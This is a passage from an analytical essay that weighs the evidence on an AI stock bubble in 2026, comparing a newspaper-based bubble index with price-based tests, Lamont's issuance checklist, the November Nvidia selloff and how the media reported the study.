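The Belfast index also did not rise during the bubbles in bicycle and brewery shares in the mid-1890s. Quinn and colleagues suggest that these bubbles were confined to two minor industries.

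Different kinds of alarm can predict opposite returns. In *Economic Narratives and Market Outcomes*, Mai and Pukthuanthong (2021) measured newspaper coverage of several recurring economic stories, including panics and stock bubbles. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that often appear together, and took steps to prevent look-ahead bias and account for changes in word meanings. In 7 million *New York Times* articles from 150 years, more coverage of panic predicted higher market returns. In 2 million *Wall Street Journal* articles from 130 years, more coverage of stock bubbles predicted lower returns.

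Both results make sense. In a panic, investors sell until prices are low enough to reward anyone willing to hold shares, so later returns tend to be good. Talk of a bubble is more common when prices are high. An index of general alarm could therefore give the same reading near the top of a boom as near the bottom of a crash. The language that Grotteria and colleagues' model looked for, such as mentions of euphoria and excessive speculation, should help distinguish the two, but warnings from regulators and worries about valuations can continue long after prices start to fall.

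The bubble story predicted lower returns only when measured with the *Journal*'s articles. Mai and Pukthuanthong attribute such differences to newspapers tailoring their stories to their readers. The Nasdaq result uses a single publication, so it too may depend on the choice of publication.

### The cost of selling too early

In December 1996, the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller presented research to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, arguing that stocks were overvalued, according to EconoTimes' *1996 Stock Valuation Warning Preceded Dot-Com Reversal by Years* (2026). On December 5, the Fed's chairman, Alan Greenspan, famously warned of "irrational exuberance". The Nasdaq was then at around 1,300 and went on to quadruple, according to Mark (2026) in *Greenspan called it irrational exuberance. The Nasdaq quadrupled anyway*. It kept rising for more than three years, so a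 forecast of low returns over the next 12 to 24 months would have been badly wrong.

The table compares an investor who kept 100 in the Nasdaq with one who sold that December and earned 5 percent a year in cash. It uses the quadrupling and the 77 percent fall, and ignores dividends and taxes.

| Date | Kept the shares | Sold in December 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1996 | 100 | 100 |
| Peak, March 2000 | 400 | 117 |
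| Low, October 2002 | 92 | 133 |

The seller did better in the end, but only after more than three years in which other investors made large gains. Many would not have waited that long. A seller who bought back when the index had tripled would have had about 36 of an original 100 left at the low, far less than someone who had never sold. Betting against the Nasdaq would have been even worse. A bet of 100 placed in December 1996 would have been down 300 at the peak.

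An investor who sells must also decide when to buy back. EconoTimes notes that the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6 percent in one day in October 1987, but that US stocks were above their earlier highs within two years. An investor who sold just before that crash and stayed in cash soon lost the advantage. The bubble index might be a poor guide to when to buy back, because press alarm is often greatest after prices have fallen, when Mai and Pukthuanthong's results suggest that returns will be good.

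Sputnik reported that crashes followed whenever the index rose above 40 to 50 percent, but it did not say how soon, which makes the index a weaker signal than it sounds. At the historical rate, any ten-year period has a 69 percent chance of at least one crash, regardless of news coverage. Investors in the 1990s also could not have calculated the index, because they had no language model to score 170 years of articles, and the September 2026 reading came out too late to help anyone sell near the top.

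The signal is more useful for deciding how much stock to own than when to sell it all. A standard formula in portfolio theory sets the share of savings to hold in stocks at m / (γ × σ²), where m is the expected return above that of cash, σ is the standard deviation of returns and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If m is 5 percent, σ is 20 percent and γ is 2.5, the investor should hold 50 percent in stocks. If a boom raises σ to 30 percent, the share falls to 22 percent, even if m stays at 5 percent. If m also drops to 2 percent, the share falls to 9 percent.

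Cutting back in this way costs less when the warning comes too early. Suppose an investor with savings of 100 had reduced the Nasdaq's share from 50 to 22 percent in December 1996, kept the rest in cash earning 5 percent and made no further trades. At the Nasdaq's peak, the savings would have been worth 179, compared with 259 if the investor had kept 50 percent in the Nasdaq. At the low, they would have been worth 124, compared with 112.

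## What other tests say about AI stocks

Other researchers have looked for an AI bubble in share prices, company earnings and sales of new shares instead of newspaper articles. Their answers differ about as much as Grotteria and colleagues' estimates of 97 and 40 percent. Some of the disagreement comes from their methods, but they also studied different stocks in different months.

### Tests for explosive prices

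In the example of the share worth 100 that trades at 180, the price rises by 2.2 percent in the first year and by 3.4 percent in the twenty-first, because the bubble makes up more of the price each year. Economists call such a price explosive. An ordinary share's price behaves more like a random walk, in which the next change does not depend on the current level.

Researchers look for explosive prices with an equation like this:

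change in price = a + b × previous price + noise

In a random walk, b is zero. If b is positive, the price tends to rise faster the higher it gets. Even a random walk will rarely produce an estimate of b that is exactly zero, so researchers simulate thousands of random walks and call a price explosive only if its result is higher than those of, say, 95 percent of the simulations.

Suppose a share's monthly prices are 100, 102, 105, 110, 118 and 131. The best-fitting b is about 0.6. If the share then falls back to 100 and the researcher includes that month, b drops to −0.9 and the test no longer detects the bubble. To avoid this, researchers repeat the test over many windows. The most widely used version is PSY, named after Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu. For each month, it tries many starting dates and keeps the strongest result. It dates the start of a bubble to when that result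 rises above the threshold, and the end to when it falls back below.

Two of PSY's inventors have applied it to the AI boom. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, tested the Nasdaq and the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) from January 2017 to January 2025. For the individual stocks, they controlled for movements in the market and the industry. They found bubbles at some point in the Nasdaq and all seven stocks. Between December 2022 and January 2025, they found bubbles in all of these except Apple.

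Those data end 20 months before the September 2026 reading. In a 2026 follow-up, *From Innovation to Speculation*, Basele, Phillips and Shi still report clear signs of a bubble in most of the seven, concentrated in a few companies such as Nvidia. They warn that index fund investors may be less diversified than they think.

### The Cornell test, stock by stock

The usual thresholds for these tests are set for shares whose price swings stay about the same size, but AI shares have been calm in some periods and volatile in others. A burst of large swings can push the result over the threshold even when there is no bubble. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) describe a version of the test they developed at Cornell University to allow for changing volatility. They applied it to daily prices for the Magnificent Seven and five other companies that make chips or AI infrastructure.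 To ignore brief spikes, they dated a bubble only if the result stayed above the threshold for at least two months.

The table compares their results with those of Basele and colleagues.

| | Basele and colleagues, December 2022 to January 2025 | Sarkar and Wells, 2022 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Bubble | No bubble (from 2020) |
| Alphabet | Bubble | Bubble |
| Amazon | Bubble | No bubble |
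| Apple | No bubble | No bubble |
| Meta | Bubble | No bubble |
| Microsoft | Bubble | No bubble |
| Nvidia | Bubble | Bubble |
| Tesla | Bubble | No bubble |

The two teams agree on only three of the eight rows. Among the other five companies, Sarkar and Wells found bubbles in the chipmakers TSMC, Broadcom and Micron and the software company Palantir, but not in ASML, which makes chipmaking machines. An older test that ignores changes in volatility found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies, a result Sarkar and Wells consider implausible.

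Their threshold would wrongly flag about one random walk in ten, so one of their six detections could easily be a false alarm. It is unlikely that all six are, although shares in the same industry move together and can produce false alarms together.

The test dated the start of a bubble in TSMC to September 2025 and in Alphabet and Micron to October 2025. All three bubbles were still going when the data ended in 2026. But Micron was the only one of the 12 for which a 95 percent confidence interval ruled out a random walk, so the evidence for a bubble in Alphabet is weaker than the precise start date suggests.

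Sarkar and Wells link Alphabet's bubble to stronger results at Google's cloud business, and Nvidia's to unexpectedly high earnings in November 2023. They treat this match with the news as support for their method. But higher earnings make a share worth more, so the match is also a reason to doubt that these were bubbles, if a bubble means prices higher than future income can justify. The end of a bubble, as the test dates it, also doesn't mean a crash. The test dates the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but the shares traded at about $147 that November, up from $18 in January 2023.

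### Which stocks the 97 percent refers to

Because results differ this much between companies, it matters which stocks Grotteria and colleagues mean. CFi.CN refers only to "AI-related stocks", and neither it nor Wilkins names the companies or an index. The study's test of later returns uses the Nasdaq, which includes many companies that have little to do with AI. The language model read coverage of financial markets in general, and in a passage Wilkins quotes, the researchers write that the method warns of "a financial bubble". The 97 percent may therefore describe alarm about the whole market, which the researchers attribute to AI because most of the alarm was about AI.

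Whether AI stocks are in a bubble may depend on the part of the industry. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, reviewed the evidence up to May 2026 and divided the industry into layers. Chipmakers had large and growing sales. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $81.6 billion, of which $75.2 billion came from data centers. The big cloud companies had strong finances. The developers of AI models were growing fast, but their valuations may have relied on optimistic profit margins and on circular financing, in which companies fund their own customers. Many companies that sell AI applications earned little and faced competitors with similar products. Wang and Chen concluded that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics".

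Suppose a fund has 80 percent of its money in chip and cloud companies at fair prices and 20 percent in application companies at twice what they are worth. For every 100 invested, the fund holds shares worth 90. Few people would call that a bubble, even though the application companies are in one. An investor in the fund and an investor in only the application companies could therefore correctly give opposite answers about whether "AI stocks" are in a bubble.

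Tests based on daily share prices also leave out private companies, which in May 2026 included some of the model developers that worried Wang and Chen most.

### The Bank of England and Goldman Sachs

On the same day in October 2025, according to CEIBS, the Bank of England warned of an elevated risk that share prices would fall, while Goldman Sachs argued that the market was not yet in a bubble because prices largely reflected earnings. Goldman also calculated the long-run dividend growth needed to justify share prices, which was implausibly high but still lower than at the peak in 2000.

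Both banks could have been right, because prices can fall a long way even if there was no bubble. Wealth Professional's *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* describes a European Central Bank analysis that similarly implies AI shares were a risk whether or not their prices were rational.

Technology companies at first paid for the AI boom mostly with their own profits and shares, which limited the danger to the financial system. Debt had become a bigger concern by October 2026. Companies had issued about $466 billion of AI-related debt that year, compared with $101 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that CEIBS cites.

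Whether shares looked expensive depended a good deal on the measure. In October 2026, the S&P 500 cost 19.0 times the earnings that analysts expected over the next year, almost exactly the ratio's ten-year average, CEIBS reports. But it cost 41 times its average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years, up from 39 in November 2025. The two ratios imply that analysts expected earnings of about 2.2 times that ten-year average. If the analysts were right, the market was not especially expensive by recent standards.

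Analysts have usually been too optimistic about earnings growth. Owen Lamont, the Acadian economist who puts the chance of a bubble at 70 percent, compared their forecasts with actual results, according to Puresource News. Since 1985, analysts had predicted that S&P 500 companies' earnings would grow 13 percent a year, but earnings grew about 7 percent. By June 2026, their long-term forecast had reached 20.2 percent a year, above an earlier high of 18.6 percent. If earnings grew 7 percent a year for five years instead, they would end up 44 percent below the forecast.

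### Lamont's checklist

Lamont, in *We are Not in an AI Bubble*, defined a bubble as a self-sustaining rise in prices that leads to "the speculative trading of an obviously overvalued asset". That is narrower than prices beyond what future income can justify, because the overvaluation has to be obvious. His checklist, the "Four Horsemen of the Bubble Apocalypse", had these results as of December 2025:

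| Sign | Question | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overvaluation | Are prices unreasonably high by historical standards and in experts' opinion? | Plausibly |
| Bubble beliefs | Do unusually many investors think prices are too high but will keep rising? | Yes |
| Issuance | Are companies selling unusually large amounts of new shares? | No |
| Inflows | Are unusually many new investors buying? | Yes |

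Lamont gave the most weight to overvaluation and issuance, which are easier to measure and compare over time. Executives know their own companies well, so when they sell shares, that suggests they think the price is high. In 2000, new shares issued over a year, minus buybacks, came to more than 5 percent of the market's value. In late 2025, the figure was −0.9 percent, so Lamont concluded that there was no bubble yet.

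He also said in advance what would change his mind. Acadian's *Bubble Watch, Part 4* said that a huge wave of initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public, in 2026 would be a sign that the bubble had arrived. His later change of view is more credible because he chose the test beforehand.

By November 2026, net issuance over 12 months had reached $2.4 trillion, or 3.1 percent of the market's value, and Lamont believed all four signs were present. But Lichtenberg reports that $2.2 trillion of this was SpaceX, which went public in June. Lamont's method counts the company at its full market value. The remaining $192 billion is about 0.25 percent of the market. Lamont conceded one company was not enough to make a wave, but thought waves might look more concentrated in a market dominated by a few very large companies.

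The Magnificent Seven's net issuance was $276 billion, more than the whole market's total without SpaceX, so the rest of the market must have bought back about $84 billion more than it issued. The change that shifted Lamont's view came from SpaceX and a few very large technology companies. They may have been selling shares because the shares were overpriced or because they needed money for data centers. Lamont said he wasn't sure which when asked, and that it could be both.

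Lamont also thought that a rise of about one percentage point in real long-term interest rates had strengthened the case that stocks were overvalued. If a share pays income of 5 and growth is 2.2 percent, its value under the formula D / (r − g) falls from about 180 to 132 when the required return rises from 5 to 6 percent. But he told Fortune that the market was "not absurdly overvalued". A successful Anthropic IPO and hundreds of smaller ones would make him more certain of a bubble.

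The 70 percent refers to the US stock market as a whole. Lamont deliberately excluded bubbles limited to a few sectors from his estimate. An AI-driven bubble in the whole market would almost certainly include AI stocks, so his probability of a bubble in those stocks should be at least 70 percent.

### The case that there was no bubble

The best argument against a bubble is that a technology that raises profits can produce the same price pattern. Suppose a company's income grows by 5 percent one year, then by 10, 20 and 40 percent as customers adopt its product. If its shares always cost 20 times its income, the price rises from 100 to 194 at an accelerating rate, and a test for explosive prices may detect a bubble even though the price rose only as fast as income.

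Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, measured how often the PSY test detects a bubble where none exists. They simulated stock markets in which a new technology raised dividend growth for a while and then faded. None of the markets contained a bubble, and a sound test should have raised a false alarm in about 5 percent of them. PSY raised one in 93 percent when applied to prices, and in 100 percent when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends.

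They then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's real price the technology could explain, using productivity, spending on information technology and the number of patents. They fitted this relationship to the years before each boom, subtracted the explained part and ran PSY on the rest. For the dot-com bubble, the remainder was explosive from December 1999 to March 2000. For the AI rally from 2020 to 2025, they found nothing explosive in the remainder, and the result held with 121 other fitting periods.

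This is a serious challenge to Basele and colleagues' finding of a bubble in the Nasdaq, but it doesn't prove there wasn't one. A company whose shares have soared can easily raise money for computers and research, so a bubble can increase the same measures that Haiqiang Chen and colleagues use to explain prices. Part of the bubble is then mistaken for an effect of technology. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, so they treat finding a bubble as stronger evidence than not finding one. They also found that the relationship between prices and technology changed over time in both booms, which makes it less certain how much of the prices technology explains.

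This method may also detect bubbles late. It detected no unexplained explosiveness in the Nasdaq until December 1999, about three months before the peak, while Sarkar and Wells date the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995. The test could therefore miss a bubble that was already well under way, and a clean result up to 2025 is weak evidence about September 2026.

In October 2026, Nvidia's shares cost about 18 times the next year's expected earnings, according to CEIBS. If Nvidia's earnings stayed at the expected level and it paid them all out, a buyer would receive 5.6 percent of the purchase price each year without reselling the shares. Cisco and other leading technology companies had far higher ratios in 2000.

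The weak point in this argument is that the earnings may not last. In *One AI bubble has already burst*, Rogelberg (2026) reported in March that the research firm Capital Economics thought AI shares had already become cheaper relative to earnings, but that the earnings might be unsustainable. If Nvidia's earnings fell by half, its price-to-earnings ratio would rise from 18 to 36 at the same share price.

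Nvidia's earnings depend heavily on what other technology companies spend on data centers. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend about $730 billion on data centers and other infrastructure in 2026, 78 percent more than in 2025. CEIBS applied two published methods to that spending and found that it would need to bring in $261 billion to $879 billion a year in revenue. The spending could plausibly pay for itself at the lower figure, but at the higher one the companies would probably have to cut back, and chipmakers' earnings would fall.

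A shortage of electricity and building sites may stop companies from building too many data centers. That would protect the value of existing ones, but it could also limit how many more chips Nvidia can sell.

### How independent the evidence is

The table sets the main results beside what each used as evidence.

| Source | Evidence | Covers | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grotteria and colleagues | Newspaper articles | AI stocks, September 2026 | 97% or about 40% chance of a bubble |
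| Basele and colleagues (2025) | Share prices | Nasdaq and seven stocks, to January 2025 | Bubble in the Nasdaq and, since December 2022, six of the seven |
| Sarkar and Wells | Share prices | Nasdaq and 12 companies, to 2026 | Bubbles in six companies, none in the Nasdaq since 2020 |
| Haiqiang Chen and colleagues | Share prices and technology measures | Nasdaq, 2020 to 2025 | No bubble detected |
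| Goldman Sachs | Dividend growth implied by prices | Stock market, October 2025 | Not yet a bubble |
| Lamont | Valuations, surveys, share sales and inflows | US stock market, November 2026 | 70% chance of a bubble |
| Wang and Chen | Review of several kinds of evidence | AI companies, May 2026 | Bubble-like pricing in some layers |

These sources broadly agree that prices were high or had risen unusually fast in at least part of the market. They disagree about whether future income could justify those prices, which determines whether there was a bubble.

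The agreement among these tests is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because nearly all of them rely on share prices. If prices doubled while earnings stayed the same, price-to-earnings ratios would double, and tests for explosive prices would be more likely to detect a bubble. Companies would also have more reason to sell shares. In Lamont's data since 1990, they sold more when the market was expensive. Journalists would notice too. The Economist's guide to spotting bubbles starts with share valuations.

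Grotteria and colleagues used a model to look for several kinds of language, including warnings from regulators, so an article about the Bank of England's warning could raise their bubble index. Treating the warning and the index as separate signs of a bubble would then count the warning twice. Investors who say in a survey that the market is overvalued may also have read that in a newspaper.

Two sources probably add the most to the evidence from share prices. Lamont's data on share sales, which reflect what executives know about their own companies, point toward a bubble, while Haiqiang Chen and colleagues' technology measures point away from one.

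## The fall in AI shares and the reporting of the study

AI shares were still rising in September 2026, the month of the 97 percent reading. CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported on September 14 that Capital Economics saw AI in the "late stages of a bubble". The firm's best guess was that the bubble would begin to burst in 2027. Technology shares sold off that week after AI executives warned about the technology's risks, but the Nasdaq ended the week higher. On September 21 it closed at a record, according to The Brussels Times' *Nasdaq surges to a new record as AI stocks drive Wall Street* (2026).

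The Nasdaq set another record on October 6, when Nvidia's market value was close to $6 trillion. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026) quotes the head of equities at the bank UBS, who had "strong conviction in the AI growth story" but noted that fewer stocks were driving the gains.

In early November the Nasdaq lost 5.52 percent in a day, its largest daily fall in 19 months, according to Radar Digital's *Nasdaq falls 5.52% and enters correction amid AI stock selloff* (2026). On November 20 it lost another 5.3 percent, and Nvidia lost 14 percent. Bomey's Axios report *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (2026) puts Nvidia's loss since October 6 at 47.5 percent, in line with CFi.CN's figure of "about 48 percent".

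Much of that loss disappeared on the next trading day. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive whose resignation it had announced earlier in the month, and the shares rose 31.5 percent, as The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported. An investment of 100 in Nvidia on October 6 was worth 52.5 on November 20 and 69 on November 23.

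| Date | Nasdaq close | Below the October 6 record |
|---|---|---|
| September 21 | 27,122 | 2% |
| October 6 | 27,600 | 0% |
| November 20 | 22,618 | 18% |
| November 23 | 24,090 | 13% |
| December 1 | 24,800 | 10% |
| December 4 | 24,187 | 12% |

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) gives the December 1 figure. Shares fell again on December 4 after reports that Nvidia would probably delay its quarterly filing and that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

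Some accounts give a larger loss because they use another index. trend.at's *US-Börsen mit sehr starken Gewinnen* (2026) reports a 20 percent fall since early October, but it puts the index at 26,595 on November 23, far above the Nasdaq Composite in the table. This is probably the Nasdaq 100, which covers only the exchange's largest non-financial companies.

### Krugman's explanation and the scandal at Nvidia

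A few hours before the rebound on November 23, the economist Paul Krugman argued in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026) that investors had finally noticed that nothing was holding AI shares up. He relied on the Buffett indicator, the total market value of US stocks divided by US GDP. At the end of September, the indicator was well above its level at the dot-com peak, and AI companies made up almost half of the S&P 500.

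Krugman considered whether AI could justify such prices by speeding up economic growth or shifting income from workers to company owners. Even if it did both, the shares would be worth their price only if today's AI leaders captured the profits. Krugman doubted that they would, because they faced growing competition, including from Chinese models that do most of the same work at a fraction of the cost. He admitted he was less confident than he had been about the housing bubble 20 years earlier.

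This is an argument that prices were too high, but it does less to explain why they fell in November, since neither the high valuations nor the Chinese competition was new.

Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, pointed to specific news instead. Nvidia's board was investigating Huang over an affair with a woman whom US officials have accused of having ties to Chinese intelligence. A report also claimed that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and inflation was higher than expected. Analysts still thought the shares could rise a lot.

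The rebound supports Ehsan's account, because a change of chief executive does not alter how much customers will pay for AI. Nvidia had lost more than $2.5 trillion in market value since its peak and regained nearly $1 trillion on the day Huang returned, according to Global Times' *US stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026).

But the scandal can't explain the whole fall. In the early November sell-off, the chipmakers AMD and Micron each lost more than 17 percent, while Nvidia lost about 9 percent. Bomey lists causes that affected the whole industry, including tighter credit, doubts about whether AI spending could last, and midterm votes for moratoriums on data centers.

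Interest rates are a weaker explanation for the fall, because bond yields also fell, and lower yields normally make shares worth more. The yield on ten-year US government bonds was at least 5.28 percent on October 6, when shares peaked, and 5.08 percent on December 2, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

### Why the fall does not confirm the index

The reading is for September, but the first known coverage of the study is from November 18, when Roush quoted Toby Nangle's article about it. By then the Nasdaq had fallen more than 10 percent from its record. The authors may have calculated the reading earlier, but nobody outside the team could test it as a forecast of the fall. Editors are also more likely to cover a paper about a bubble when shares are falling, so the 97 percent figure might have attracted much less attention if the Nasdaq had kept rising.

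The Nasdaq closed at about 23,880 on November 19, judging by the next day's close and percentage loss. Investors who sold then because of the news would have avoided the fall on November 20, but by December 4 the index was about 1 percent higher than when they sold.

Even a forecast published in September would have been hard to judge by a single fall. In the earlier illustration, the chance of a crash within six months was about 15 percent if the 97 percent figure was right and 8 percent if the 40 percent figure was right. A crash would therefore favor the higher figure by a factor of only about 1.7, and someone who had found the two figures equally believable would then put the odds at 64 to 36 in favor of the higher one. Six calm months would have been even less informative, because they were likely under either figure.

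Whether this was a crash is also debatable. The economist Zhu Ning would confirm a bubble only after a fall of 40 to 50 percent. Nvidia's closing price had fallen that far on November 20 but no longer met the threshold on November 23, and the Nasdaq never came close to it. One proposal in *is the ai industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, would avoid such reversals by counting a bubble as popped only if the shares of companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google fell by a set percentage and stayed down for a set time.

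If the Nasdaq's yearly returns have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, as assumed earlier, the standard deviation of its two-month returns is about 10 points. It would then lose 12 percent or more in roughly one in ten two-month periods, whether or not there was a bubble.

Prices can also fall sharply because a company's prospects have worsened. The share in the earlier example is worth about 180 if investors expect its income to grow by 2.2 percent a year. If bad news cuts the expected growth to 1.2 percent, the share is worth about 132, or 26 percent less, but it was fairly priced before and after the news. Nvidia's shares also lost 26 percent in November, up to the 28th, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). Tighter export controls and moratoriums on data centers would reduce the company's future sales.

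Nvidia's shares fell by a quarter even though its quarterly revenue had risen 103 percent in a year and it had just raised its revenue outlook. This suggests that the shares had been overpriced. But Reuters had reported that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounting, which gave investors a reason to trust those results less. The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether an asset's price far exceeds its intrinsic value, and a fall in the price does not reveal that value.

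### Expecting a collapse and preparing for one

London Business School published the article by Grotteria and Othen with a picture of a falling share index, under a title saying that the bubble was bursting and that readers should expect a "major market collapse". But Techkoll reports that the researchers distinguish between identifying a bubble and predicting when it will burst. It is unclear whether Grotteria, Othen or someone else wrote the title.

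A 97 percent chance of a bubble in September does not show that one was bursting in November. In the same illustration, the chance of a crash within two years would still be only 47 percent, so "expect" is too strong.

The summary's advice to "prepare for a crash" is easier to defend because it doesn't depend much on which of the study's models is right. A company that needs to borrow next year might sensibly arrange the loan now if there is a 15 percent chance that credit will dry up, or even an 8 percent chance if waiting could be ruinous.

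News sites picked up the title's wording. Wilkins writes in Futurism that the academics think the bubble may be bursting "at this exact moment". The headline of *Une étude estime à 97 % la probabilité que les actions liées*, on the French site Developpez.com, says the study points to a major crash ahead. The Ukrainian site 24 Kanal made the strongest claims. Its headline says scientists have proved that the bubble exists, and its summary says they also predict when it will burst.

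### Who reported the 40 percent

The table compares how six accounts presented the study's estimates.

| Account | Date | How it presents 97 percent | About 40 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grotteria and Othen (summary) | November 25 | As the study's result | Not given |
| CFi.CN | November 27 | As the highest estimate | Not given |
| Sputnik | November 27 | As the most pessimistic of three | Given |
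| The Intellectualist | November 27 | As the top of a range | Given |
| Techkoll | November 28 | As one model's estimate | Given |
| Wilkins | December 1 | As the method's overall result | Not given |

Wilkins mentions that the researchers used three models but omits that two of them gave much lower figures. CFi.CN's use of "up to" at least suggests that some estimates were lower.

Some of the articles that give the 40 percent figure rely on other news outlets, so they are not independent checks of the paper. An AI system wrote Techkoll's article and a person reviewed it. The article relies on the Swedish business channel EFN, which relies on CNBC. The Intellectualist takes the figure from the technology publication Computing. Later articles in such a chain would repeat any early mistake, and several outlets may give the same number only because they copied it from the same source.

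Wilkins also misreads the 94 percent as a probability, when it is the share of comparisons the index got right for the dot-com bubble. The dynamic factor model's probability for 2000 was 92 percent, so the error barely changes the comparison between the two booms. It matters more for judging the method, because a ranking score is evidence of how well the index worked, while a probability would be one of the index's outputs and could be wrong.

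CFi.CN also wrote on November 27 that Nvidia was about 48 percent below its peak. That had been true a week earlier, but the rebound on November 23 had cut the loss to about 31 percent.

### Could publicity raise the index?

Coverage of the study can't have affected the September reading, but alarming articles about it could raise later ones.

The effect depends on which publications the researchers score. Suppose a month has 230 financial articles with an average score of 0.15, and that monthly averages have a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier example. Adding one article that is about the study and scores 0.9 raises the average by 0.003, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Adding ten such articles raises it by 0.03, or about 0.8 standard deviations. *The Economist* is unlikely to print ten articles about one study in a month, but a collection of news websites could easily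 contain that many.

A higher reading could then attract more coverage. If each rise of 1 standard deviation led to articles that raised the next reading by 0.2, the total rise would be 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 and so on, or 1.25. The feedback would exaggerate the alarm by a quarter and then die out. The total would grow without limit only if each round of coverage had at least as much effect as the one before.

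Researchers could remove articles that mention the study, but it would be much harder to remove its influence on a columnist who read about the 97 percent figure and wrote a more worried article without citing it.

The September reading may have had a related problem, because articles about that month's sell-off would have combined financial news with AI executives' warnings about the technology. A language model could have counted some of those warnings as alarm about share prices, even though a company's shares can be fairly priced when its AI is dangerous.

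Publicity could also make a bubble less likely. The Irish Times' *Could all the AI bubble warnings actually be a positive?* (2025) describes a study which found that when investors worry that a market is in a bubble, it tends not to be in one. If warnings persuade investors to buy less, the loudest warnings might come before bubbles that never fully form, and the index would seem to have given false alarms. But Campbell and colleagues found no detectable effect of journalists' forecasts on railway share prices in the 1840s, so the effect of publicity may be small.

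The feedback would be more serious if newspapers also decided whether there had been a bubble. As an alternative to its price-based rule, *is the ai industry in a bubble* suggests accepting that an AI bubble has popped if *The Economist* and four other news organizations all say so. Coverage of the study could then raise the index and also influence the editors whose verdict would be used to judge whether the index had been right.
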